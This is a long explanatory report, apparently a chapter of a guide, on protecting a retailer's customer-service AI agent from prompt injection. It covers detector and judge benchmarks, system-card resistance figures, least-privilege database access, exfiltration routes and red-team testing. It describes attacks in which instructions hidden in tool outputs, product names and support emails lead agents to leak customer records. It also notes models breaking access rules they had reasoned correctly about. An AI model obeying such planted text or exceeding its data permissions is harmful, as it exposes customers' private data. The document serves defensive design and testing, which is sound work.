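The pattern rules that Munirathinam tested caught only about 37% of the injected instructions that read like ordinary tasks, since nobody can list every way of wording a request. Learned detectors and model judges don't depend on such a list. A learned detector is a small model trained on examples of injected and harmless text. A model judge is a general language model that the retailer prompts to decide whether a text is an attack. Either can run at the gate between the lookup tool and the agent, after the wording rules.

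### How a detector and a judge score text

A learned detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model until injected examples tend to score high and harmless ones low. The operator chooses a threshold (the default is usually 0.5), and the gate flags any text that scores above it.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors and two judges on the text that agents' tools return. Fourteen of the detectors have fewer than 600 million parameters, so they are small enough to run on every tool output. They can read only 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time. Some split a longer text and keep the highest score among the pieces, but most cut the text off and never score the rest. A business customer's list of 80 orders could easily exceed 512 tokens, so the retailer's gate should split long results itself.

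A judge can take more into account. Liu gave each judge the user's request together with one tool output, and asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do anything beyond that request. The judge had to answer "Yes" or "No". Liu turned the answer into a score by reading the probability that the model gave to each word:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The operator can then set a threshold, as with a detector.

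Like a pattern rule, a detector that sees only a single line of text must give it the same score whoever wrote it. For example, a request to email an order history could come from the customer or from a note planted by a stranger. A model judge that also sees the customer's request can compare the line with it.

However, giving the request to a small detector doesn't necessarily help. Sheltron, one of the fifteen detectors, has a slot that can hold the request. When Liu put the request there, Sheltron's false-alarm rate on harmless customer-service outputs rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's developers do not document this use and may never have trained the model for it.

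A judge is also a language model reading a stranger's text, so an injected instruction may change its verdict. The retailer should give the judge no tools, so that an attacker who manipulates it can cause a wrong verdict but cannot use it to fetch or send data.

### Replaying tool calls

To measure false alarms, a tester needs tool outputs that are known to be harmless. Liu took them from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging. τ-bench simulates customer-service agents that use the databases of a retailer and an airline, so it more closely matches the furniture shop. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for every task.

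Liu ran those calls without a language model and saved the tools' outputs. Nobody had planted anything in the databases, so every output was harmless. This gave 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 outputs from 675 τ-bench tasks.

To produce the injected outputs, Liu planted published attacks in the databases and ran the same calls again. Liu labelled an output as injected if it differed from its clean version and as harmless otherwise. Liu had first tried searching each output for the planted text, but AgentDojo reformats text and changes its line breaks, so the search labelled every output carrying one of the attacks as harmless.

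τ-bench has no place for an attack, so Liu added instructions to product names, which an outside seller could write on a marketplace. The 62 instructions came from InjecAgent, and they produced 584 injected outputs. A courier note puts an outsider's words inside a structured record in much the same way. Another field or another set of attacks could still favour different detectors, as Liu acknowledges.

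The third test used BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and answers to programming questions with instructions planted in them. Buyers already rely on BIPIA. A 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai used two of its tasks and concluded that a detector called PIGuard was effective against this kind of injection.

### Scores that do not carry over

To compare detectors, Liu set each one's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless items in a test, then counted the attacks it caught. A gate checks far more harmless outputs than injected ones, so a detection rate achieved with many false alarms is of little use. The table gives the detection rate at 1% false alarms for seven detectors and both judges, along with the false alarms at the default threshold.

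| Check | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA | Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged at the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 46.2% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 4.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 11.0% |
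| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | 4.4% |

A buyer who chose a detector by its BIPIA results would have picked PIGuard, which caught 95.1% of the attacks there. On AgentDojo, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the attacks at its default threshold, but it also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. When Liu limited the false alarms, it caught only 2.1% of the AgentDojo attacks.

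The fifteen detectors' ranking on BIPIA was unrelated to their ranking on AgentDojo. The rank correlation was 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation was 0.28, which is low enough to be chance. Prismor and Sheltron nearly swapped ranks.

The judges did moderately well on both agent benchmarks but worse than the best detectors. They were small, older models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A few harmless outputs with high scores also made the Llama judge's threshold unstable on AgentDojo, where its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 75%.

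All the attacks were fixed texts from public benchmarks. An adaptive attacker would lower every detection rate in the table, so Liu treats the figures as upper bounds. Liu also chose each 1% threshold on the test's own harmless items, whereas a retailer has to choose one before it sees its traffic.

### What the training data explains

Liu explains these reversals by saying that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including whole emails and tables, in PIGuard's published training data. None of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test were among them, but the same generator produced both halves of the benchmark, and BIPIA's rules insert attacks from both into the same kinds of document.

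The same training data allowed a more controlled comparison because it contains 53 of the 62 InjecAgent instructions, as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When the instructions appeared in τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying one of those 53 and 55.8% of the outputs carrying one of the other nine. This suggests that training on an attack's wording is not enough for PIGuard to detect it reliably inside a tool output.

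Horizon-Labs, by contrast, led on both agent benchmarks after training on inputs that had the same structure as the test inputs but apparently not the same attacks. Its developers publish the script that assembles its training data. Liu searched the five sources that contain injections in documents and tool responses, and found no attacks from any of the benchmarks.

The evidence that familiar wording doesn't help is fairly good, though it depends on only nine unfamiliar instructions. The evidence that familiar form determines whether a detector catches an attack is weaker, because the detectors also differ in size, age and design. Sheltron's developers trained it on agent inputs too, but it caught only a fifth of the AgentDojo attacks. Meta mentions no such training for its two Prompt Guard 2 detectors, but both caught more than half of the attacks on each agent benchmark. Liu could search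 only for exact copies, and could check only two of the fifteen detectors, because the other developers publish too little about their training data.

For the retailer, a detector's training data is a better guide than its best score, because a detector trained on emails and chat prompts may have learned little about a customer record with twenty labelled fields.

### False alarms on ordinary records

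False alarms were more predictable across benchmarks than detection. Detectors that often flagged harmless outputs on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too (rank correlation 0.67). False-alarm rates on ordinary prose did not predict rates on these benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 66.9% of harmless τ-bench outputs.

The damage is larger when counted in tasks, because one flagged output stops the whole task. At its default setting, ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 80.3% of the τ-bench tasks, PIGuard 20.9% and Horizon-Labs 1.6%. If the same rates held for the retailer's 200 daily conversations, ProtectAI v2 would interrupt about 160 of them, PIGuard about 42 and Horizon-Labs about three.

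The flagged outputs contained no instructions. PIGuard gave its highest score, 1.00, to a message confirming that a password had been updated. Formatting caused some of the false alarms. When Liu removed the field labels from AgentDojo outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false-alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while it caught about as many attacks as before. Sheltron accepts a tag for the source of a text. It flagged 85.6% of harmless τ-bench outputs with a general tag and 4.4% with the tag for tool results.

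These changes are free and the retailer should try them, but they do not make an unsuitable detector effective. Even without the labels, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The retailer can repeat Liu's method on its own system without any attacks or a language model. Its programmers can run a few hundred typical lookups against a test database of invented customers, save the results and count how many a detector flags.

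### Detectors on contracts

Heimann and colleagues found similar reversals when they ran eleven trained detectors, several of them also in Liu's study, on commercial contracts. Four flagged more than 60% of the clean contracts in Ivo AI's collection. One of them, TestSavant, had flagged only 1.8% of Liu's harmless τ-bench outputs. Some of the difference arises because the contracts have a median of 13 chunks and a single flagged chunk is enough to flag the whole contract.

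Horizon-Labs was again among the best, but flagged 15.4% of the clean contracts. With its threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught 38.0% of the attacks planted in that collection. Its score also often rose when Heimann and colleagues inserted an ordinary clause or a harmless instruction, so it was partly detecting the edit itself.

Heimann and colleagues wrote 504 sentences to find out what the detectors respond to. The sentences combined the same few phrasings with different purposes, some manipulative and one harmless. A detector that recognised purpose would flag the manipulative sentences far more often than the harmless ones. Wolf Defender, the best of the eleven detectors, flagged them 28 percentage points more often, while Horizon-Labs flagged them slightly less often. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as a judge, flagged them 98 points more often.

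Surrounding text also hid attacks from some detectors. Heimann and colleagues scored each attack alone and then inside a contract. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of the four bluntest attacks on their own, but only 2% of the contracts containing them. This is a reason to score a courier note separately before adding it to the rest of the record. However, very short texts can cause false alarms. Prompt Guard 1, Meta's older detector, flagged 64-token fragments of harmless contracts far more often than 96-token ones, and most courier notes are shorter than either. The retailer has to test its detector on text of the length it will receive.

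### Judges on contracts, alone and in pairs

Heimann and colleagues used two Claude models from Anthropic as judges, the expensive Opus 4.8 and the cheaper Haiku 4.5. They gave each model a chunk of a contract and a two-part test based on whom an instruction was aimed at and what effect it would have.

Opus flagged none of the 1,193 clean contracts in the two collections. It also gave every attacked contract a higher score than its original version. Haiku separated attacked contracts from the originals almost as well but flagged 1.7% of clean contracts in one collection and 5.0% in the other. Its main weakness was flagging a harmless instruction that asked AI reviewers to include the contract's effective date. It did this in 80% of the contracts where Heimann and colleagues had inserted the instruction.

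They then combined the two models. Haiku checked every chunk and passed only those it flagged to Opus, and the system raised an alert only if Opus flagged them too. On Ivo AI's contracts, this pair caught 90.0% of the attacks with no false alarms, at under a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone. It no longer flagged any of the harmless requests for a date. A cheaper alternative, accepting Haiku's verdict only when its confidence was at least 95%, saved 0.02 cents per contract. It caught 84.4% of the attacks and still flagged the harmless request 65% of the time.

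A second judge that reviews only the first judge's alerts can cancel them but cannot add new ones. Opus was not given the 10% of attacks that Haiku missed, so the pair could catch at most 90%.

Both judges also detected some of the texts that contain no command, which none of the trained detectors could reliably do.

These judges did much better than Liu's, probably for at least two reasons. They were larger, newer models, and they were asked a different question. Liu asked about actions the user had not requested, and the Qwen judge caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that try to change an answer. Heimann and colleagues' attacks all try to change an answer, and their question covers that. The retailer mostly fears actions, such as an email to a stranger, but a false statement that a customer has passed an identity check could do as much harm, so its judge's instructions should cover both.

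The contract results come from fixed attacks, and Heimann and colleagues did not measure delay. Opus 4.8 is also no longer current. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November. Newer models may judge better, but nobody has repeated the contract tests with them.

With about 400 queries a day, the retailer might not need the cheaper first stage. It could send every result to a strong model judge, and the delay would probably matter more than the cost.

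### A trained guard that reads written policies

Salesforce has measured that delay for A2X Guard, which combines features of a detector and a judge. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes the product, which checks messages from customers' personal AI agents before they reach a company's systems. It is a model trained for one job and scores each message in a single pass, as a detector does. It also reads the conversation so far and the company's policies, written in plain English, as a judge does, so staff can change a refund limit without retraining the model.

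The company tested it on 391 conversations containing 5,212 messages and 1,608 policy violations, and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna acting as a judge under the same rules:

| | A2X Guard | GPT-6 Luna as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 75% | 79% |
| Harmless messages flagged | 2.3% | about 33% |
| Time per message | 0.068 seconds | about 0.8 seconds |

These rates cover the 17 kinds of problem that A2X Guard checks for, including untruthful statements and requests that stray from the task. Joseph and colleagues give no separate figure for hidden instructions, so the rates don't show how well each system detects injection. The comparison also covers only one setting for each system. A judge that flags a third of harmless messages is far too strict to use, and a higher threshold would lower both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate.

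Even 2.3% adds up over a conversation. The test conversations averaged 13 messages. If false alarms were independent, a harmless conversation of that length would have about a one in four chance of at least one:

1 − 0.977¹³ ≈ 26%.

The retailer would therefore want such a guard to send most alerts to staff and block only at the highest scores. A2X Guard's speed is more encouraging. A judge that takes 0.8 seconds would add 1.6 seconds to a conversation with two lookups, which a customer might notice, but the customer would not notice A2X Guard's delay.

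### How well current models resist injection

A detector matters less if the agent's own model ignores the attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks (those hidden in third-party content) in the company's tests, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

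The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. The high score may partly reflect familiarity with that attacker, as PIGuard's score on BIPIA reflected familiarity with that benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* says of the earlier models that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

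In a less reassuring outside test, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran 1,810 selected attacks on agents that wrote code, called tools or operated a computer. An attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts at a scenario against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol. Any customer could make that many attempts on a support agent by opening 15 tickets.

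Anthropic's results are consistent with this. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

Resistance can vary a great deal with the setting. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that one type of attack on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker who made 200 attempts had a 78.6% chance of success. Safeguards reduced the chance over 200 attempts to 57.1%. The retailer's agent runs in neither setting, so the developers' figures are only a rough guide to its resistance.

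Neither Liu nor OpenAI measured how often a detector catches the attacks that models follow, so their results don't show how much a detector would add. If the attacks that fool a strong model also look harmless to a detector, the retailer would get little benefit from the detector but still have to deal with most of its false alarms.

Resisting injected instructions also doesn't stop a model from disclosing data by mistake. OpenAI tested Astra on deliberately difficult workplace tasks in messaging, email and sales software, and the model sent data where it should not have gone in 4.3% of them. With instructions on when to ask the user for approval, the rate was 4.5%. The tasks were difficult because they involved ambiguous requests, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, so a check for injected text would have found little.

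## Limiting what a missed attack can reach

Some injected instructions will get past every filter and detector, and the agent's model will obey some of them. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises designers to judge the possible damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the retailer's support agent can run any query on the customer table, an attacker could read all 50,000 records. The retailer can reduce that damage by restricting what the tools can do, even if it fails to detect the attack. OpenAI compares such restrictions to the limits on human support staff, who also deal with people trying to mislead them.

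### A login for one job

The agent's database login limits what it can do in the database, and the setup instructions for many published tools specify a more powerful login than the tools need. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, examined 254 public MCP servers that connect language models to SQL databases. They classified the rights specified in each server's setup instructions and the operations in its code as reading, writing or administration. For 207 servers (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher class of rights than the code used. The instructions for 47 servers specified root, superuser or all privileges, although 31 of those servers only read and inserted rows.

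The comparison covers only instructions and code, so careful developers may have installed these servers with fewer rights. It also leaves out queries that exist only at runtime, and some servers may need more rights for those. But a retailer that follows the setup guide is likely to give its agent more rights than it needs.

The retailer should create a login that only the support agent uses. It might let the agent read orders, deliveries and a few customer columns, and add replies to tickets. It would give no access to payment histories or secret keys. The retailer should choose the columns carefully, because visible data can reveal hidden data. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a user who is not allowed to see salaries but can work them out from hourly wages and hours worked.

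Sharing one login among several programs would undo this work. The login would need enough rights for the most demanding program, and the database could not identify which program had sent a query. Ma and colleagues built a system, also called MAP, for companies that cannot easily separate their logins. It runs on the database's host computer, identifies the program behind each query, and blocks any operation above that program's class. It added 28 microseconds to the average query and reduced median throughput by 13.6%. MAP could stop a read-only agent from deleting the customer table, but not from copying it, because MAP does not check which rows a permitted query reads.

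Telling a model the access rules is a poor substitute for enforcing them. Fei and Yang gave models ordinary questions and a list of the tables and columns that the user's role could access. In 21,502 test cases on 53 databases, many systems that wrote good SQL under unrestricted access often broke these rules. Some models reasoned correctly about the rules and then wrote a forbidden query. Extra training and worked examples helped only a little. Fei and Yang therefore want the database to keep enforcing the rules, though they note that a rejected query can leave the user without an answer. The retailer has good reason to describe the rules in the prompt as well, so that the agent wastes fewer queries.

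### Rows for one customer

A login that can read the order table can still read every customer's orders. Row-level security can narrow this to the customer in the conversation. A programmer adds a rule to the table so that the database returns an order only if its customer number matches the one stored for the current session. The retailer's software stores that number once the customer passes the identity check. If the model then queries all orders, the database returns only that customer's.

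In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) use a furniture retailer's chatbot as one of their ten case studies. One of their suggestions is to bar the chatbot from other users' data for the whole session. More generally, they recommend that an agent never have more rights than the person it serves, and preferably fewer.

Several mistakes can defeat the rule. The agent's login may be exempt from row-level security, as in the Supabase demonstration. Programs also tend to reuse open database connections, so the software has to clear the customer number when a conversation ends. Otherwise, the next customer may see the previous one's orders. If no number is stored, the rule should return no rows.

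The identity check has to search all customers before anyone is verified, so it must be handled separately. It can run under its own login, in code that returns only a customer number to the software and nothing to the model.

Letting the agent write its own SQL is also risky, because in some databases an ordinary query can change the session's stored customer number. The agent could switch to another customer's number, and the database would then apply the rule to the wrong person.

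### Fixed lookups

The agent cannot change the stored number if it writes no SQL. The retailer can therefore use prewritten queries, like the one for order-number searches, for everything the agent looks up. Half a dozen queries, including ones for the customer's recent orders, the status of one delivery and the progress of a refund, might cover most conversations.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the strictest form of this design the action-selector pattern. The model picks an action from a list, and the software carries it out and sends the result straight to the customer. Text planted in a record cannot influence the model because the model never reads the record. The drawback is that the agent cannot discuss a late order with a customer, only send its status.

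The retailer will probably want the model to read the results, since customers with late parcels expect an explanation. A planted instruction can then mislead the model again, but the model can only choose from the same few lookups for the same customer. It cannot request the whole table because no lookup returns it.

Summers and colleagues object that developers who write queries in advance must predict all the data that future tasks will need. This is a serious problem for an analyst, who asks new questions every day. It matters less in customer support, where most questions recur and a person can answer the unusual ones. If the software logs the requests that no existing query could serve, developers can see which queries to add next.

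A customer's own message may also contain an attack, such as an attempt to talk the agent into a large discount. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest removing the message from the prompt once the model has chosen a lookup, so that the model writes its answer from the result alone. This protects the price, but the answer may ignore something the customer said, so the retailer might use this method only for quotes and refund offers.

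### Closing every exit

A thief also needs a way to get the data out. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) analysed this in *MATRA*, using a scenario in which a developer runs a small booking platform with the help of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The agent reads support emails, queries the live customer database and reports to the developer through the chat app Telegram. A customer with little technical skill sends a support email containing hidden instructions to try to get other customers' data.

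The attack has to mislead the agent and get the data out. Van hamme and colleagues rate how likely each step is by its easiest route, because an attacker would choose that one. The whole attack gets the lower of the two ratings, since it fails if either step fails. They combine this likelihood with the harm to get a risk score from 1 to 9.

| Way out | No controls | Sandbox without network access | Sandbox, approved recipients and link filtering |
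|---|---|---|---|
| Command that contacts the internet | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
| Email | Open | Open | Blocked |
| Image or link in a chat message | Open | Open | Blocked |
| **Risk score** | **9 (very high)** | **9 (very high)** | **3 (moderate)** |

The sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent runs its commands. Cutting off its network access leaves the score at 9, because the email tool runs outside the sandbox and Telegram loads images automatically, which gives the attacker two easy ways to send data out. The score falls only when the developer also restricts email to approved recipients and removes web addresses that carry data. Even with these measures, an attacker still has a high chance of misleading the agent, because reading customers' emails is part of its job.

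These scores are expert judgements on a coarse scale, and nobody measured how often such attacks succeed. The argument does not depend on the exact scores, because if an attacker can get data out by any of three routes, blocking one achieves little.

Van hamme and colleagues also estimate that a read-only login would lower the risk of corrupted booking records from 6 to 3. Like other read-only measures, it would not prevent disclosure.

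The retailer can remove some exits altogether, which is safer than inspecting what passes through them. The agent doesn't need an email tool if ordinary code sends order confirmations from a template. It doesn't need to make web requests if the shop's own server collects tracking updates every hour and stores them with the orders. Without those two tools, the support agent would have two exits left, the chat window and the ticket of the customer it is serving. Supabase's server has an option called feature groups that lets a developer switch off tools the agent doesn't need.

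### One record instead of 50,000

Suppose a thief plants an instruction in their own courier note and no filter catches it. The agent reads the note only while serving the thief, and its lookups then return only the thief's record, so the thief gains nothing even if the model follows the instruction exactly.

To reach someone else's data, the thief needs to plant text that the agent reads while serving other people. If the shop also sells other companies' furniture, a dishonest seller could use a product description. Suppose this product comes up in 20 of the day's 200 conversations and the model obeys the instruction every time. If the agent could query the whole table, any one of those conversations could expose 50,000 customers. With lookups tied to the verified customer, each conversation can expose only one, so the most the agent could misuse is

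20 conversations × 1 customer = 20 customers' records a day.

As long as the software removes unapproved images and links, even those records can reach only the chat windows and tickets of the customers they belong to. The thief would have to find another way to send data out that the retailer had overlooked, and would still receive only 20 records a day. A record budget helps if the row restriction is faulty.

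Even with limits on data, the agent could still harm the customer within a single conversation by giving out a fraudster's phone number or cancelling the customer's own order. Van hamme and colleagues treat messages that trick customers into revealing their passwords as a separate high-impact scenario. To guard against such harm, the retailer can have code insert every phone number and can ask the customer to confirm a cancellation on a separate page. The limits on data also assume that the identity check works, because a thief who passes as another customer can reach that customer's records without an injection.

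### Staff questions about many customers

This design cannot serve staff who need to see many customers at once. The agent could not tell them:

- which of yesterday's parcels are late
- who bought a wardrobe that the manufacturer has recalled
- whether several accounts with recent refunds share an address
- what this month's complaints have in common

Widening the support agent's login for these tasks would be a mistake. Staff should use a separate tool under their own logins, but they are entitled to read much more than the support agent, so row-level security would permit most of what a thief wants. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an outsider blocked by access control can still trick an agent serving an authorised user into misusing that user's rights.

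Beurer-Kellner and colleagues redesign an SQL agent so that the model never reads the contents of the database. In the usual version, the model writes a query, reads the result, and keeps revising its queries and analysis code until it rates the answer as good enough, so text planted in the database can redirect it. In the redesigned version, the model writes both the SQL and the Python code that analyses or charts the result. Conventional software then runs the code and shows the output to the user, with any planted instruction treated as ordinary data.

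The retailer's staff could use this agent to list late parcels, recalled wardrobes or accounts that share an address. The main drawback is that the model cannot detect a bad result. If a query returns no late parcels because it searches for "late" and couriers write "delayed", a member of staff has to spot the mistake and ask again. Showing the model a few sample rows could fix this, but planted text could then influence it again.

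The person asking the question can still attack the agent, or may paste in a customer's message that contains an attack. The model might then write harmful Python code, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues run the code in a sandbox that has only the connections it needs. The sandbox does not stop the analysis from revealing data that the user should not see, so the retailer still has to limit what each staff member's login can access.

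The question about complaints is harder because answering it requires reading the tickets. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' map-reduce pattern sends each document to a separate model call with no access to tools. For the retailer, each call could return one category from a fixed list, such as "damaged", "late", "missing parts" or "other", and ordinary code would count the answers. An instruction planted in a ticket could put that ticket in the wrong category but could not affect the others. Staff would get reliable counts of the listed problems. The method would not identify new kinds of complaint, but staff could look for them by reading the tickets marked "other".

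### Policies on where data may travel

Access rights determine which records an analyst can read, but not how a query may combine them. For example, an analyst who may read every refund could publish average refunds by street. If only one household on a street had a refund, the street's average would reveal the exact amount.

Summers and colleagues propose data flow control for such cases. An administrator writes a policy that names the tables it covers, sets a condition on the records behind each row of a result, and specifies what the database does if the condition fails, such as dropping the row or stopping the whole query. In one of their examples, a member of the public receives a row only if it combines at least three people's records. Summers (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, adds the rule that an agent serving one customer must never use another customer's data.

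To enforce these policies, software rewrites a query before it runs so that the database checks the contributing records as it calculates the answer. For the table of refunds, the rewritten query would also count the customers included in each average and leave out any street with fewer than three. The same technique could improve the record budget, which cannot count customers in a result that contains no customer numbers.

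Another proposed policy is meant to stop prompt injection. Each row carries a mark showing whether a person or an automatic check has cleared its text, and the database drops any result based on uncleared rows. This makes the check hard to bypass but no more accurate, so if a pattern rule clears a reworded attack, the policy lets it through.

The 2025 proposal tested only speed. One simple policy added almost no time to most of the standard database queries tested. Summers found similarly low overhead on five database systems, and also tested a policy on 1,000 updates, 30% of which broke a rule about the order of changes. The policy blocked all of the forbidden updates and none of the others. GPT-5.2 made the same decisions but took about a hundred times as long. Neither study included an attacker. Both systems also check each query separately, so several permitted queries could together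 reveal what a policy was meant to hide.

Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, extended the policies to agents' tool calls and tested them against attacks. Depending on the benchmark, 30% to 74% of attacks succeeded without a defence, compared with 0.2% to 14% with the policies. On AgentDyn, which includes shopping tasks, an agent running the model Qwen3 235B completed 61% of its tasks and no attack succeeded. Each of nine other defences either let many attacks through or prevented the agent from completing many of its tasks.

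When a policy blocked a call, the software sent the agent a message explaining which condition had failed and where to find suitable data. The share of completed tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher with these messages than with no defence, but 36.2 points lower than with no defence when the software ended the task at the first violation.

The AgentDyn result is weaker evidence for data flow control than it looks. The benchmark puts attacks in the same documents as information the agent needs, so a rule based on where data came from cannot separate the two. The researchers therefore added a policy in which a language model looks for instructions in the text, and an adaptive attacker might get past this check. They also tested only one style of attack on AgentDyn. Another language model wrote most of the policies, and on a different benchmark some were so strict that they blocked safe actions.

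Data flow control would add little protection to the retailer's support agent once fixed lookups and row-level security were in place. It would be more useful in the staff tool, where people may read many records but should publish only totals.

### Asking a person to approve

For actions that these limits still permit, the retailer can require a person's approval. Supabase, which wants users to approve every tool call, also tells them to check that no part of the call is off screen, where an attacker could hide it. If staff approved each of the support agent's 400 daily queries and took 15 seconds over each, they would spend

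400 × 15 seconds = 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes a day,

almost all of it on harmless lookups. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions, and that people who find the requests annoying stop reading them. Even an alert reviewer may miss data hidden in an email or fail to understand a technical command.

Approval works better when requests are rare and easy to judge. With fixed lookups tied to one customer, the retailer doesn't need to approve reads. It could reserve approval for large refunds and exports from the staff tool, perhaps ten requests a day. Ordinary code should write each request from the tool call, because a misled model could describe a harmful action as a routine one. For an export, the request should show the number of customers, the columns and the recipient.

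Some jobs may be unsuitable even with approval. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the NCSC advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs". An agent that read every customer's messages and could email anyone would probably be unsuitable, since a reviewer would have to compare each email with thousands of records.

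A reviewer can judge a change to the database more easily after seeing its effect. Van hamme and colleagues describe a developer who asks an agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. With no attacker involved, the model omits the payment condition and cancels the paid bookings too. They recommend running such changes in a transaction, which the database can undo until someone confirms it. A busy developer could easily overlook the missing condition in the SQL, but would be much more likely to notice a message saying that most of the cancelled bookings were paid.

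## Testing the whole defence before and after release

The retailer's agent now has several checks around it, and testing each one separately does not show how well they work together. Suppose two checks each catch 60% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the pair catches 84%, but if both miss the same attacks, it still catches only 60%. The retailer therefore has to test the complete system, and should do so on a copy with the same model, tools, rules and database permissions as the live one. The copy should hold only invented customer records and send every outgoing message to an inbox the retailer controls.

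### Collecting harmless material

The test starts with harmless tool outputs from the agent's own work. The programmers can collect these by replaying typical lookups, as Liu did. They should include difficult cases, such as the wardrobe ticket and messages from customers who want the shop to ignore an earlier email.

The proportion of difficult cases in a test can greatly change the result. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that examine the record of an agent's tool calls after a session. One flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of deliberately difficult ones. Changing the mix of sessions could therefore more than triple the measured false-alarm rate, so the retailer should report the two rates separately.

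The retailer also needs to run whole tasks with the defence on and no attacker. *AgentShield* (2026), which describes a decoy-based detector, did this with all 97 AgentDojo tasks, five times each. Repetition helps because a model can behave differently each time, although 485 runs of 97 tasks reveal less than 485 different tasks would. The testers should check that the agent finished each task correctly and also look for leaks, since Baek and colleagues found leaks in routine tasks without an attacker.

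### Choosing attacks and holding some back

The retailer can test with the large sets of attacks that researchers have published instead of inventing its own. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), who work for the software company StackOne Technologies, built AgentRedBench, a benchmark that suits business agents. It has 215 scenarios with five types of attack across 24 services, such as Gmail and Salesforce. Without a guard, between 32% and 81% of the attacks succeeded, depending on which of eight models ran the agent. Dingeto and Leeney criticise earlier benchmarks for covering only a few services and replaying the same attack text.

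A poor detector can look excellent when the test attacks repeat the same text. In the AgentDojo sessions that Abbasi and colleagues used, at least one of five fixed strings appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones. A rule that searched for those strings would score almost perfectly on these sessions but catch few attacks elsewhere.

Someone other than the rule-writer should therefore hold back part of the attack set. They should split the set by technique, because a random split would probably put rewordings of the same attack in both parts. Once the rule-writer studies a held-back attack to fix a rule, that attack is no longer a fair test, and the retailer has to replace it.

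The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how thorough a test was. *PIPETTE* (2026) examined attacking an agent automatically and then retraining its model on the attacks that worked. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that one attack tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282, but the model retrained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. In the worst case, new attacks succeeded against it on 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the model retrained on the smaller collection. The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the other three set-ups.

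The researchers explain that such tools tend to reuse a trick that works, so a large collection may contain thousands of rewordings of a few attacks. Although forty tasks are a small sample and the retailer may never retrain a model, it can still sort the successful attacks by technique and report how many techniques the testers tried and how many worked.

### Each checkpoint alone, then all together

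The testers can then run the same attacks and harmless tasks in four configurations:

1. With every check in report-only mode, to find out how often the agent's model follows the attacks and which checks would have fired.
2. With one check active at a time, to measure what each one stops and what it disrupts.
3. With every check active, which is how customers will meet the system.
4. With every check active except one, repeated for each check, to find the attacks that only the missing check stops.

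Testers should test each limit without the model as well as testing the full configuration, because an early check can hide a fault in a later one. If the wording filter blocks an attack, the agent never sends a query, and the testers don't find out that a programmer has set the record budget to 20,000 instead of 200. To test a limit without the model, they can call the lookup tool directly and request another customer's orders. The result then doesn't depend on whether the attack works on the model in that run.

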